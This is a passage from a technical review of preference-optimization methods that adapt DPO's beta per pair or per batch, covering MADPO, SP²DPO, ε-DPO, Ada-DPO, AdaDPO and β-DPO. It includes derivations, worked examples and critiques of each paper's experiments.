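| −3 | 3.79 | 0.0002 |
| −10 | 0.07 | 1 |

In the table, MADPO changes the weight most for pairs with slightly or moderately negative margins, which it almost removes. Pairs with a margin of −7 or below keep their full weight. When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight lies between 0.5 and 2 whatever the settings, and with these settings it never exceeds 1.42. This pattern seems to differ from the paper's description of MADPO as amplifying the signal from hard pairs and damping it for easy ones.

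### Whether MADPO's weight acts as a beta

In the loss, $w$ is a weight, since it does not change the beta inside the sigmoid. But Rho argues that $w$ has the same effect as a low beta on hard pairs and a high beta on easy ones.

This is partly true for hard pairs. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, 73% of annotators would choose the better one. MADPO multiplies the weight of labels favoring the better response by 1.34 and the weight of the other labels by 0.07, which puts about 98% of the total weight on the better response. The optimal margin then rises from 1 to 3.97, and at a beta of 0.1, the optimal gap rises from 10 to about 40. Lowering beta to 0.025 without reweighting would give the same gap.

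The two changes act differently early in training. At a gap of zero, a beta of 0.025 gives a gradient weight of 0.013, while MADPO gives 0.067. MADPO combines the wide final gap of a small beta with the strong early gradient of a large one. The argument also depends on conflicting labels. If a dataset has one label per pair, labels can conflict only across similar pairs, and the model reaches the optimal gap only to the extent that it generalises between them.

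The comparison with beta mostly fails for easy pairs. Rho states that the optimal margin is $c \cdot m$ for every pair, but the proof covers only pairs below the threshold. For pairs above it, solving the loss in the paper's appendix gives an optimal margin of $m + \log w$. Since $w$ is never below 0.5 for these pairs, damping lowers the optimal margin by at most 0.69. With the settings in the table, a margin of 10 falls to 9.6, whereas $c \cdot m$ would give 0.65. The lower weight slows learning on easy pairs but hardly changes how far the policy should eventually move from the reference model.

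Rho also proves a bound on how much an error in the reward model's parameters can change the loss. The bound tightens as the training data grows, but includes a factor that increases exponentially with the size of the rewards. This factor must be at least 1.2 million for the reward model to produce a margin of 7, so the bound is unlikely to be useful in practice. The weight can also change quickly within the bound, falling from 1 to 0.004 between margins of −7 and −6.

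### MADPO on one summarisation task

Rho tested MADPO on Reddit TL;DR with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training both the reward model and the policy with LoRA on 97,712 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It compared each pair of summaries in both orders, and a model won only if its summary was preferred both times. The results are net win rates, or wins minus losses.

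MADPO's net win rate was 31% to 35% against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and 65% to 68% against IPO. Against β-DPO it was only 2.2% to 11.3%. With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate is up to about 3 points, so the smallest of these leads may be due to chance.

An ablation compared parts of the method with the model before preference training:

| Method | Net win rate against the starting model |
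|---|---|
| DPO | 42–45% |
| Weights only above the threshold | 48–52% |
| Weights only below the threshold | 80–83% |

The full method performed about as well as the below-threshold weights alone, except when the model always chose the most likely token, where the full method had a net win rate of 5.2%. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from hard pairs matters most. But the amplification is modest, so the benefit more likely comes from MADPO removing pairs whose labels the reward model contradicts. These pairs also fall below the threshold, so the ablation does not separate the two effects.

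A sweep of $c_{\max}$ fits both explanations. At a beta of 0.1, raising $c_{\max}$ from 2 to 6 improved the net win rate from 39% to 58.7%. But in the example settings above, the same change lowers the weight at a margin of −1 from 0.45 to 0.01. Correcting labels with ArmoRM barely helped Gao and colleagues, which is evidence against the filtering explanation, but they used UltraFeedback, and the TL;DR labels may well be noisier. The simplest test would be to run ordinary DPO on the pairs that the reward model and the annotators rank the same way.

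Rho tuned DPO less than β-DPO and MADPO. All the methods shared a learning rate of 0.00002, and DPO got three runs, with betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. For β-DPO and MADPO, Rho also searched the methods' own settings, one after another. These choices matter, since the sweep at a beta of 0.1 never came near the 80% in the ablation. A different beta or some other setting must account for the gap of about 20 points. It would be useful to test DPO at other learning rates and at betas below 0.01.

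The signal requires a second training run on a 7-billion-parameter model and a pass over the data to score it. For TL;DR, the annotators' confidence scores could have served as a signal without this extra training and scoring. Rho kept only pairs that had these scores, but MADPO's weights do not use them. Comparing the two signals would have shown whether the reward model was worth training. Rho acknowledges that one task and one model family are not enough to claim that the method works generally.

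### Annotations from language models

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, used language models to judge each pair. For every pair in UltraFeedback, they asked three models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) to fill in three fields:

- the main kind of difference between the responses: safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness or style
- the magnitude of the difference, from 0 to 1
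- the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the difference is real and the recorded preference justified

If a pair differs in several ways, the annotator picks the one that comes first in this list of categories. Beta depends only on the two numbers:

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{magnitude} \times \text{confidence}$$

The category has no direct effect on beta. A safety failure and a difference in style get the same beta if their magnitudes and confidences match, although two of the three annotation prompts tell annotators to score style differences low.

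Suppose a rejected response contains a clear factual error, and an annotator gives the pair a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9. Beta is then 0.224. A pair whose responses differ in tone might get 0.3 and 0.4, for a beta of 0.062. At the start of training, the factual pair has 3.6 times the gradient weight of the tone pair. The two weights become equal at a gap of about 10, and beyond that the tone pair has more influence. He and colleagues want important and reliable pairs to shape the model most strongly, but their rule guarantees this only early in training.

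Each annotator scores every pair three times, once with a prompt that stresses caution about doubtful labels, once with a prompt about how much the model could learn from the pair, and once with a prompt for a relative comparison. The default method takes each annotator's median over the prompts and then averages the three annotators' betas. In the paper's example, the prompts produce scores of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90 for magnitude times confidence. The median gives a beta of 0.046, whereas the mean would give 0.121 because of the outlier.

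This takes nine calls per pair, or about 550,000 for the 61,023 pairs that remained after cleaning. (The final dataset has 59,960, because some annotations failed.) Training takes no more compute than ordinary DPO, and anyone can reuse the betas to train another model on the same pairs. This doesn't work when the responses come from the model being trained, as in many recent experiments, because each new model then produces new pairs.

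### What the annotations added

He and colleagues trained four models and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They compared the annotated betas with the best of three fixed betas (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and with random betas drawn evenly from 0.03 to 0.3.

| Model | Before training | Random betas | Tuned DPO | Default annotation | Best annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81% | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
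| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96% | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68% | – | 32.57% | – | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65% | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default method's LC win rate was 0.06 to 0.63 points lower than tuned DPO's on all three models where both appear. These gaps are small, and the default method's raw win rates were slightly higher. It appears to have come close to tuned DPO without improving on it.

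The last column shows the best result for each model from many combinations of annotator and prompt, nine of them with a single annotator and a single prompt. Its gains include 0.10 points on Qwen and 1.07 on Gemma. He and colleagues picked the best combination for each model on the same benchmark that they report, and it differed from model to model. They picked the DPO result the same way, but from only three candidates. Chen and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.8 points for LC win rates on this benchmark, so a lead of about one point after choosing from a longer list is not good evidence of an improvement. Because the combination was chosen separately for each model, the claim that annotation avoids tuning for each model holds only for the default method.

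The DPO search may also have covered the wrong range of betas. It included none below 0.1, although the annotated betas go down to 0.03 and many other studies get their best results at 0.01 or 0.05.

The default annotations beat random betas by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points, which suggests that the judgements contain useful information. But the random betas average 0.165, and the annotated ones probably have a different average and spread, which could explain some of the difference. Shuffling the annotated betas among the pairs would keep the average and spread the same and show whether it matters which pair gets which beta.

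### When the signal is wrong

All four signals contain errors, and the methods handle them very differently. The table compares how they treat one mislabelled pair at the start of training, with an ordinary beta of 0.1. Ordinary DPO would give this pair a gradient weight of 0.05 in favour of the worse response.

| Method | Signal for the mislabelled pair | First gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| MallowsPO-θ | average entropy | 0.050 |
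| Soft label | p = 0.2 | 0.030, toward the better response |
| MADPO | margin of −3 | 0.00001 |
| MADPO | margin of −10 | 0.050 |
| SP²DPO | magnitude 0.5, confidence 0.1 | 0.022 |

MallowsPO offers no protection against wrong labels, because entropy contains no information about whether a label is right. SP²DPO reduces the damage from wrong labels but cannot remove it, since beta never falls below 0.03. MADPO nearly discards the label when the reward model scores the rejected response moderately higher than the chosen one, but gives the label full weight when the gap is large, even though a labelling error is most likely then.

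The rule makes an exception for very negative margins because the formula would otherwise give a margin of −10 a weight of about 7,500. Rho tested the exception by reversing the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large margins, and turning off gradient clipping. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the exception but stayed close to DPO's with it. This shows that the exception keeps training stable, but the pairs with reversed labels still had their full weight. Setting the weight to zero below the threshold would be just as stable and would remove those pairs.

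The opposite error occurs when the label is correct but the outside quality estimate is wrong. Soft labels are the most vulnerable to this, because a probability below one half makes training favour the worse response. MADPO can almost completely discard the pair. In SP²DPO, the error can at most put beta at the wrong end of a tenfold range, so the limits on beta act as a safeguard.

Errors are also more likely when the signal is not independent of the labels. Rho trained the reward model on the same pairs the model later scored, so it could have memorised some wrong labels and given those pairs positive margins. Training on one half of the data and scoring the other, as Gao and colleagues did to measure difficulty, would avoid this. He and colleagues told their annotators which response the dataset preferred, which may have made them too ready to agree. They could have hidden the label and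 checked whether the annotators chose the same response. Taking a median over prompts cannot correct a bias that all the prompts share.

The random betas give a rough idea of how much a completely uninformative signal lowers scores. With them, the three models with results scored 1.4 to 2.8 points lower than with tuned DPO, a larger difference than the best gain from annotation. Some of that drop may come from the average beta of 0.165, and a run with beta fixed at that value would show how much.

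## Beta set for each pair from the model's own confidence

Some methods set each pair's beta from numbers that DPO already computes for that pair, which takes less compute than an outside estimate of quality. ε-DPO, by Lee and colleagues, estimates whether a slightly different beta would separate the two responses better. Ada-DPO learns a temperature for each pair as part of the loss. AdaDPO, a different method, gives the chosen and rejected responses in a pair different coefficients.

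### How ε-DPO chooses a beta

Lee and colleagues start from beta's role as the inverse temperature of a classifier. They split the log-ratio gap into two parts, $h = z - \gamma$, where

$$z = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The model's preference probability is then $\sigma(\beta(z-\gamma))$. Only $z$ changes during training, and it measures how strongly the policy favours the chosen response.

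For each pair, the method compares $z$ under three policies: the current one, and the two that training would have produced at slightly different betas,

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If $z$ falls steadily from $\beta^-$ through $\beta$ to $\beta^+$, a lower beta would separate the responses better, so the pair gets $\beta^-$ for this training step. If $z$ rises steadily, the pair gets $\beta^+$. Otherwise, it keeps $\beta$. Lee and colleagues call this a test of monotonicity.

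### Estimating the policy at another beta

Training two extra policies at every step is impractical, so ε-DPO estimates them with a result from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They wanted to let people try different KL strengths on a trained model without retraining it.

The derivation starts from the closed-form solution, in which the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing beta by a number $\lambda$ raises the exponential factor to the power $\lambda$. That factor equals $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times a constant for the prompt, so

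$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}.$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the reference policy and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the trained one. Values above 1 extrapolate past the trained policy, which corresponds to a lower beta. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by asking Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for help making a fake credit card. At 0 the model gives instructions, at 1 it refuses, and at 10 it still refuses but its sentences start to become incoherent.

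The formula is exact, but $Z_\lambda(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same mixture to one token at a time:

$$\text{softmax}\big(\lambda f_\theta + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits, the raw scores that the two models give to every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. ε-DPO uses $\lambda = 1+\varepsilon$ for $\beta^-$ and $\lambda = 1-\varepsilon$ for $\beta^+$. DPO already runs both models on both responses, so the estimate needs no extra forward passes. However, running the reference model in advance to save memory is harder, because ε-DPO needs the score of every vocabulary item at every position, while ordinary DPO has to store only one log-probability per response.

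Besides normalising each token separately, ε-DPO makes another approximation by treating the current policy as the optimum for the current beta. This is clearly false at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, which is the optimum only for an infinitely large beta.

### A worked pair

In the pair from the background section, the chosen response went from a log-probability of −120 to −118 and the rejected response from −110 to −113, so $\gamma = -10$, $z = -5$ and $h = 5$. With beta and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.01, the two alternatives are $\beta^- = 0.00990$ and $\beta^+ = 0.01010$.

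In the exact formula, the constant $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves $z = \gamma + \lambda h$. The value of $z$ is −4.95 at $\beta^-$, −5 at $\beta$ and −5.05 at $\beta^+$. The lower beta separates the responses better, so the pair gets a beta of 0.0099.

The same calculation works for every pair. Under the exact formula, $z$ decreases with beta when $h$ is positive and increases with beta when $h$ is negative. The procedure would therefore reduce to checking the sign of the implicit reward margin.

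The token-by-token version adds a correction. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax at $\lambda = 1$ gives each token's log-ratio minus the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. Summing over both responses, the rate at which $z$ changes with $\lambda$ is

$$h - (K_w - K_l),$$

where $K_w$ is the sum of these divergences along the chosen response and $K_l$ the sum along the rejected one. For a small $\varepsilon$, a pair therefore gets the lower beta when $h$ exceeds $K_w - K_l$ and the higher beta when it falls short.

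The correction makes beta depend on response length. Suppose the divergence is 0.1 per token. If both responses have 80 tokens, the correction is zero and the pair's beta is still 0.0099. If the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one 50, $K_w - K_l$ is 7. The three values of $z$ become −5.02, −5 and −4.98, and the pair's beta becomes 0.0101 although its gap has not changed.

This seems to matter in practice. Among the extreme pairs that Lee and colleagues print, one with a margin of 30.4 gets a higher beta and one with a margin of −12.0 gets a lower one, the reverse of what the exact formula implies. In all four printed pairs, beta rises when the chosen response is longer and falls when the rejected one is longer. Four hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, but the pattern would be easy to check on a whole dataset, and if it holds, the test partly measures length.

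### Small differences that compound

The highest and lowest betas in a batch differ by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 1.02 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, whereas SP²DPO lets beta vary tenfold between pairs. In the worked pair, the gradient weight is 0.00483 at $\beta^-$ and 0.00492 at $\beta^+$. Even at a gap of 300, where the policy is already confident, the two weights differ by less than 4%.

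Because the range is so narrow, the betas nearly meet the condition for $\sigma(\beta h)$ to be a probability. Swapping the labels of a pair would swap $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$, which would break the condition by only a fraction of a percentage point.

After each step, ε-DPO replaces the baseline $\beta$ with the average of the betas it has just used in the batch. The next step perturbs that new value, so the changes compound. If beta goes down for every pair for 100 steps, the baseline shrinks to $1.01^{-100}$, or 37%, of its starting value. An epoch on UltraFeedback has about 470 steps at the batch size of 128 that Lee and colleagues use. The table shows where the baseline would end up if the shares of pairs with beta going down and up stayed constant.

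| Pairs going down / up | After 100 steps | After 470 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 101% | 105% |
| 60% / 40% | 83% | 41% |
| 75% / 25% | 61% | 10% |
| 100% / 0% | 37% | 0.9% |

With a 75/25 split, a run that starts with beta at 0.01 would finish at 0.001, even though the betas of any two pairs in a batch would never differ by more than about 2%. ε-DPO therefore also controls beta through feedback, and the direction of the drift depends on how many pairs pass each test.

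Lee and colleagues present ε-DPO as per-pair control, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version credits the results to "instance-level adaptive KL penalty control". But their February 2025 preprint has no ablation that separates the effect of differences in beta between pairs from the effect of drift in the baseline beta. Two more runs would separate them. One would give every pair the batch average, which keeps the drift and removes the differences. The other would keep the differences and reset the baseline to 0.01 after each step. Because the differences are so small, the first would probably perform like the full method and the second like ordinary DPO.

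### Changing epsilon

An experiment on the size of $\varepsilon$ gives some indirect support for this guess. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and evaluated checkpoints every fifth of an epoch. With a larger $\varepsilon$, more pairs had their beta raised and more had it lowered, and both the divergence from the reference and the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose faster. As $\varepsilon$ goes from 0.005 to 0.02, the range they searched, the largest difference between two betas in a batch grows only from 1% to 4%. But 100 downward steps in a row would reduce the baseline to 61% of its starting value at the smallest $\varepsilon$ and to 14% at the largest. A few percent of extra weight on some pairs seems unlikely to speed up the divergence noticeably, while a falling baseline easily could.

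A larger $\varepsilon$ also tended to give lower scores early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that the policy is still too far from any optimum at that stage for the estimates to be reliable, which fits the second approximation above.

A larger $\varepsilon$ changed $\beta$ for more pairs, which is odd because in exact arithmetic nearly every pair should pass one of the two tests when $\varepsilon$ is small, and increasing it should leave slightly more pairs unchanged. Rounding could explain this, since a very small perturbation of the logits may not change $z$ at the available precision. Another possible explanation is that policies trained with a larger $\varepsilon$ had moved further from the reference.

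### Which pairs go up and which go down

Lee and colleagues also applied the test to policies they trained with ordinary DPO on Anthropic HH at several fixed betas. The pairs that would get a higher beta had smaller average margins than those that would get a lower one. Lee and colleagues conclude that ε-DPO strengthens the training signal from confusing examples, because a higher beta increases the gradient. β-DPO, in contrast, raises beta when margins are large.

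The finding nearly follows from the test itself, which lowers a pair's beta when $h$ is large enough. It confirms that the length correction does not outweigh the margin on average, but it does not show that pairs with small margins should get more weight. The extra weight is also only about 1% at a given step, so it can hardly explain a visible improvement.

### Divergence and win rate on Anthropic HH

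The most useful comparison with fixed-beta DPO plots win rate against divergence from the reference model, because a method can raise its win rate just by letting the policy move further from it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the chosen responses in Anthropic HH, then trained it for one epoch with each method at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They used the same learning rate throughout, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and judged responses with PairRM.

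The comparison also included TR-DPO, which keeps beta fixed and updates the reference policy during training. One version copies the current policy into the reference every 128 steps, and the other blends the two models' weights. Both versions moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same divergence. ε-DPO's best win rate was also higher than DPO's.

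The result shows a better trade-off for ε-DPO than for TR-DPO. Lee and colleagues claim only that ε-DPO's best score is higher than DPO's, and the range of betas may have contributed to that difference. DPO's lowest beta was 0.01, while an ε-DPO run that starts at 0.01 can drift well below it. Running DPO at 0.005 and 0.002 would show whether a lower fixed beta reaches the same score. The same doubt applies to ε-DPO's higher scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where it also started at 0.01.

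### A learned temperature in Ada-DPO

ε-DPO can move a pair's beta only slightly at each step. Ada-DPO, from Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allows much larger differences. Each pair has its own scaling factor $\tau_i$, and training minimises the loss over the policy and all the factors together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\tau_i\log\sigma\Big(\frac{h_i}{\tau_i}\Big) + \rho\,\tau_i\Big], \qquad \tau_0 \le \tau_i \le \tau_{\max}$$

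This $\rho$ is a constant, unrelated to the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ or to β-DPO's filter ratio. The effective beta of a pair is $1/\tau_i$. Making beta learnable in the DPO loss would not work, because the loss would keep falling as beta went to infinity on every correctly ranked pair and to zero on all other pairs. The factor in front of the logarithm and the term $\rho\tau_i$ prevent this.

The factor in front also removes beta's effect on step size from the loss, as Kruzhilov's centered softplus does. The gradient weight in Ada-DPO is $\sigma(-h_i/\tau_i)$, with no beta multiplying it. If all pairs share one fixed $\tau$ and $\rho$ is $-\log 2$, the Ada-DPO loss is identical to Kruzhilov's.

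Hong and colleagues derive the loss from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on the worst case within a set of plausible data distributions. Here each distribution assigns probabilities to the two possible orderings of one pair. The loss uses the probabilities that make it largest, with their KL divergence from a 50/50 split limited to at most $\rho_0$. The scaling factor $\tau_i$ comes from the Lagrange multiplier on this limit, which is the penalty in the loss for each unit of divergence, and $\rho = \rho_0 - \log 2$.

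Two probabilities can be at most $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ away from an even split, so the limit has an effect only when $\rho_0$ is below $\log 2$, which makes $\rho$ negative. Hong and colleagues require only that $\rho$ be greater than $-\log 2$. With zero or positive values, which this allows, every $\tau_i$ goes to its lower bound and the method no longer adapts.

### What the scaling factor converges to

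Differentiating one pair's loss with respect to $\tau_i$ gives

$$H\Big(\sigma\Big(\frac{h_i}{\tau_i}\Big)\Big) + \rho, \qquad \text{where } H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when the predicted probability is 50% and falls to zero at certainty. At the minimum, the derivative is zero and the entropy equals $-\rho$. Ada-DPO therefore adjusts each pair's temperature until the prediction reaches this preset level of uncertainty, which is the same for every pair, unless $\tau_i$ reaches a bound first.

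For example, a $\rho$ of −0.5 corresponds to a prediction of about 80% for a correctly ranked pair and 20% for an incorrectly ranked one. The ratio $h/\tau$ is then 1.39 or −1.39, so $\tau$ is $|h|/1.39$. Hong and colleagues find $\tau$ with a few steps of Newton's method, but this formula gives the same answer directly. The table uses illustrative bounds of 5 and 50. For comparison, its last column gives the weight in a centered loss with a fixed beta of 0.1.

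| Gap h | τ | Effective beta | Prediction | Gradient weight | Weight at fixed beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 14.4 | 0.069 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 5 (bound) | 0.200 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 0.069 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 36.1 | 0.028 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 50 (bound) | 0.020 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.000045 |

Between the bounds, all correctly ranked pairs have the same gradient weight, however wide their gaps. If the policy already separates a pair well, training keeps widening the gap at full strength until $\tau$ reaches its upper bound, whereas ordinary DPO would have almost stopped learning from that pair. Hong and colleagues intend this, because they want clear preferences to produce large reward differences and ambiguous ones to produce small differences.

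They also prove that when a pair's true preference probability is known, the best $\tau$ is at the upper bound if people agree strongly enough and at the lower bound otherwise. With a $\rho$ of −0.5, the dividing line is 80% agreement. But a typical dataset has one label per pair, so in practice $\tau_i$ depends on the policy's current gap and not on human agreement. If the policy has memorised a wrong label, Ada-DPO treats the pair as a clear preference and keeps training on it.

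### How well Ada-DPO works

Hong and colleagues tested Ada-DPO on Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic HH, training Llama-2-7B with LoRA. Claude 2 compared the outputs with those of the model before preference training. Ada-DPO had a higher best win rate than DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF (a method with a hinge loss) on both tasks. A variant that replaces the upper bound with a quadratic penalty on $\tau$ had a win rate of 56.0% on HH, compared with 53.4% for DPO. The test sets were small subsets of the data, so this 2.6-point lead is weak evidence that the variant is better.

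The advantage over DPO was also significant when they selected models by accuracy on held-out preference pairs instead of win rate. This could help people who can't pay for a judge model during tuning, since the most accurate DPO model doesn't always write the best responses.

Results on TL;DR suggest that the learned factors track preference strength. The dataset includes annotators' confidence scores from 1 to 4, which training did not use, and the average $\tau$ was higher for pairs with higher scores. This is a better check than ε-DPO's comparison of margins because the scores come from people, not the policy. However, these averages do not show that individual factors are accurate.

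About 40% of the factors on TL;DR were at the upper bound, so those pairs all trained with the same beta, $1/\tau_{\max}$. Hong and colleagues also found that smaller values of $\rho$ often worked better. As $\rho$ falls toward $-\log 2$, the target prediction approaches 50%, more pairs reach the upper bound, and the method approaches a centered loss with a single low beta. A run with every $\tau_i$ fixed at $\tau_{\max}$ would be an important control, because much of the gain may come from that low beta, or from removing beta's effect on step size, rather than from adapting to each pair.

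The best-replicated results come from robotics. Hong and colleagues used the same adaptive loss to train reward models for three simulated robots, with ten seeds per task. The best policies' returns were 6%, 9% and 28% higher than with the standard loss. These experiments used small networks and trained the policies in a separate reinforcement-learning step, so they support the loss in general more than its use in DPO.

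### Two coefficients for one pair in AdaDPO

In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) vary the coefficient within a pair. They start from an asymmetry in DPO's gradients. The gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal in size, but the gradient with respect to each probability is larger when that probability is smaller, because it is divided by the probability. If the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient for the chosen response is one fifth as large as the gradient for the rejected one. They argue that DPO therefore teaches a model to avoid bad answers more than to produce good ones.

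Whether this is an imbalance depends on whether changes are measured in probabilities or log-probabilities. Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 and lowering the rejected response's by 0.1 moves their probabilities from 0.10 to 0.111 and from 0.02 to 0.018, so the chosen response's probability changes more in absolute terms. A network's outputs are logits, which are closer to log-probabilities than to probabilities. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and deliberately introduce an imbalance there.

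Their loss has a separate coefficient for each response:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_w\,\rho(y_w) - \beta_l\,\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \beta_l = \beta, \quad \beta_w = \beta e^{h}$$

Training treats $\beta_w$ as a constant and does not differentiate through it. The ratio $e^h$ makes the gradients with respect to the two policy-to-reference probability ratios exactly equal. (Using the ratio of the policy's own probabilities instead gave nearly the same results.)

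The exact version produces extreme ratios for responses of ordinary length. A gap of 5 makes $\beta_w$ 148 times as large as $\beta_l$. In the main experiments, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues therefore compute the ratio from average log-ratios per token and cap it at 2. If both responses in the worked pair have 100 tokens, the ratio falls from 148 to 1.05. The loss is then almost ordinary DPO, with about 5% more push on the chosen response. When the policy ranks a pair incorrectly, the ratio is below 1, so the push on the chosen response is weaker than in DPO, even though these are the pairs where its probability most needs to increase.

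### Why the partition function no longer cancels

DPO's derivation relies on the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancelling between the two rewards. With separate coefficients, the difference between the rewards is

$$\beta_w\,\rho(y_w) - \beta_l\,\rho(y_l) + \big[\beta_w\log Z_{\beta_w}(x) - \beta_l\log Z_{\beta_l}(x)\big].$$

The bracket is zero when the coefficients are equal and generally nonzero when they differ. AdaDPO omits it without discussion and still describes the remaining expression as a difference of rewards. Including the bracket would not fully repair the derivation, because no single policy can be optimal for two KL coefficients on the same prompt. $\beta_w$ and $\beta_l$ are best understood as weights on the two halves of the gradient.

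Without the cancellation, the loss also no longer depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In DPO, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −5 and −10. With a beta of 0.1 and a ratio at the cap of 2, AdaDPO gives the first pair a margin of 0.7 and the second a margin of 0. It therefore penalises a policy that widens the gap while making the chosen response less likely. This may be a better justification for the method than equal gradients. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues suggest that the extra push may counteract falling likelihoods, but leave this for future work.

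### AdaDPO against a grid of DPO runs

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained models with both methods at every combination of four learning rates and four betas from 0.005 to 0.1, for 16 runs per method.

| Measure | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best LC win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| Best raw win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
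| Best win rate, Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Settings with the higher LC win rate | 3 | 13 |
| Settings with the higher raw win rate | 7 | 9 |

The count of 13 out of 16 is more informative than the best scores, which differ by about one standard error. If the methods were equally good and the runs were independent, a count of 13 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The runs share training data and test questions, so the true figure is higher. The raw win rates are almost evenly split, and AdaDPO's answers were shorter in 12 of the 16 settings, so the benefit may come mostly from shorter answers. The abstract on the ICML 2026 page for *AdaDPO* describes the experiments as preliminary, which seems right for one model and one dataset.

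The cap test is the strongest evidence against the proposed explanation. If equal gradients caused the improvement, raising the cap should help, or at least do no harm, because it lets the ratio come closer to the value that balances them. Instead, at a beta of 0.01, the LC win rate fell from 44.2% with a cap of 2 to 40.5% with 2.5, 38.4% with 5 and 34.9% with 10. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues call performance robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the 3.7-point drop from 2 to 2.5 is about twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO in the best scores. The improvement may come only from a mild preference for the chosen response, in which case a constant ratio of, say, 1.1 for every pair would do as well as one computed from the model's confidence.

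## Where the methods disagree: batch or pair, larger or smaller beta

Wu and colleagues vary beta by batch because they found that per-pair values made training unstable. Lee and colleagues vary it by pair and report better results. The methods also differ in which data get the larger beta, and some raise beta for a pair where others would lower it.

### The case against per-pair beta

Wu and colleagues compared batch-level and pair-level beta in two settings. In the first, they trained on mixtures of the low-gap and high-gap versions of Anthropic HH. In the second, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO and took the margins from a separate reward model. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4 for HH and length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for SimPO.

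| Setting | Fixed beta | Per-pair beta | Batch-level beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 10% high-gap pairs | 50.17% | 49.18% | 57.68% |
| HH, 40% high-gap pairs | 29.15% | 16.82% | 34.92% |
| SimPO, PairRM margins | 44.70% | 43.84% | 45.65% |
| SimPO, ArmoRM margins | 53.70% | 49.05% | 54.86% |

In all four rows, per-pair beta did worse than a fixed beta and batch-level beta did better. Batch-level beta also beat a fixed beta by 5.6 points on mixtures with 20% high-gap pairs and by 3.3 points on those with 30%.

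It is unclear which of these runs used β-DPO's filter. The batch-level runs probably did, because their win rate of 57.68% is close to the 57.07% that the full method reached on unmixed data with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Dynamic beta alone reached 55.19%. If the per-pair runs did not use the filter, it explains part of the difference.

Wu and colleagues found that per-pair beta widened the distribution of margins. They explain that extreme betas make the updates from some pairs far too large, which magnifies the effect of outliers. They also cite earlier work showing that mini-batches reduce noise in training. This second argument is weak because a per-pair method still averages its gradients over a batch.

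Lee and colleagues also suspect that the implicit reward margin measures quality poorly and that the rule gives confusing examples too little gradient weight. The SimPO results suggest that the poor margin is not a sufficient explanation, because per-pair beta still performed worse when the margins came from outside the policy. The gap was largest with ArmoRM, which had also ranked the training responses and therefore agreed with every label.

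### How far the linear rule moves beta

A simpler explanation is that the same formula produces much more extreme betas for single pairs than for batches. β-DPO multiplies the baseline beta by $1 + \alpha(M - M_0)$, where $M$ is either one pair's margin or the average margin of a batch.

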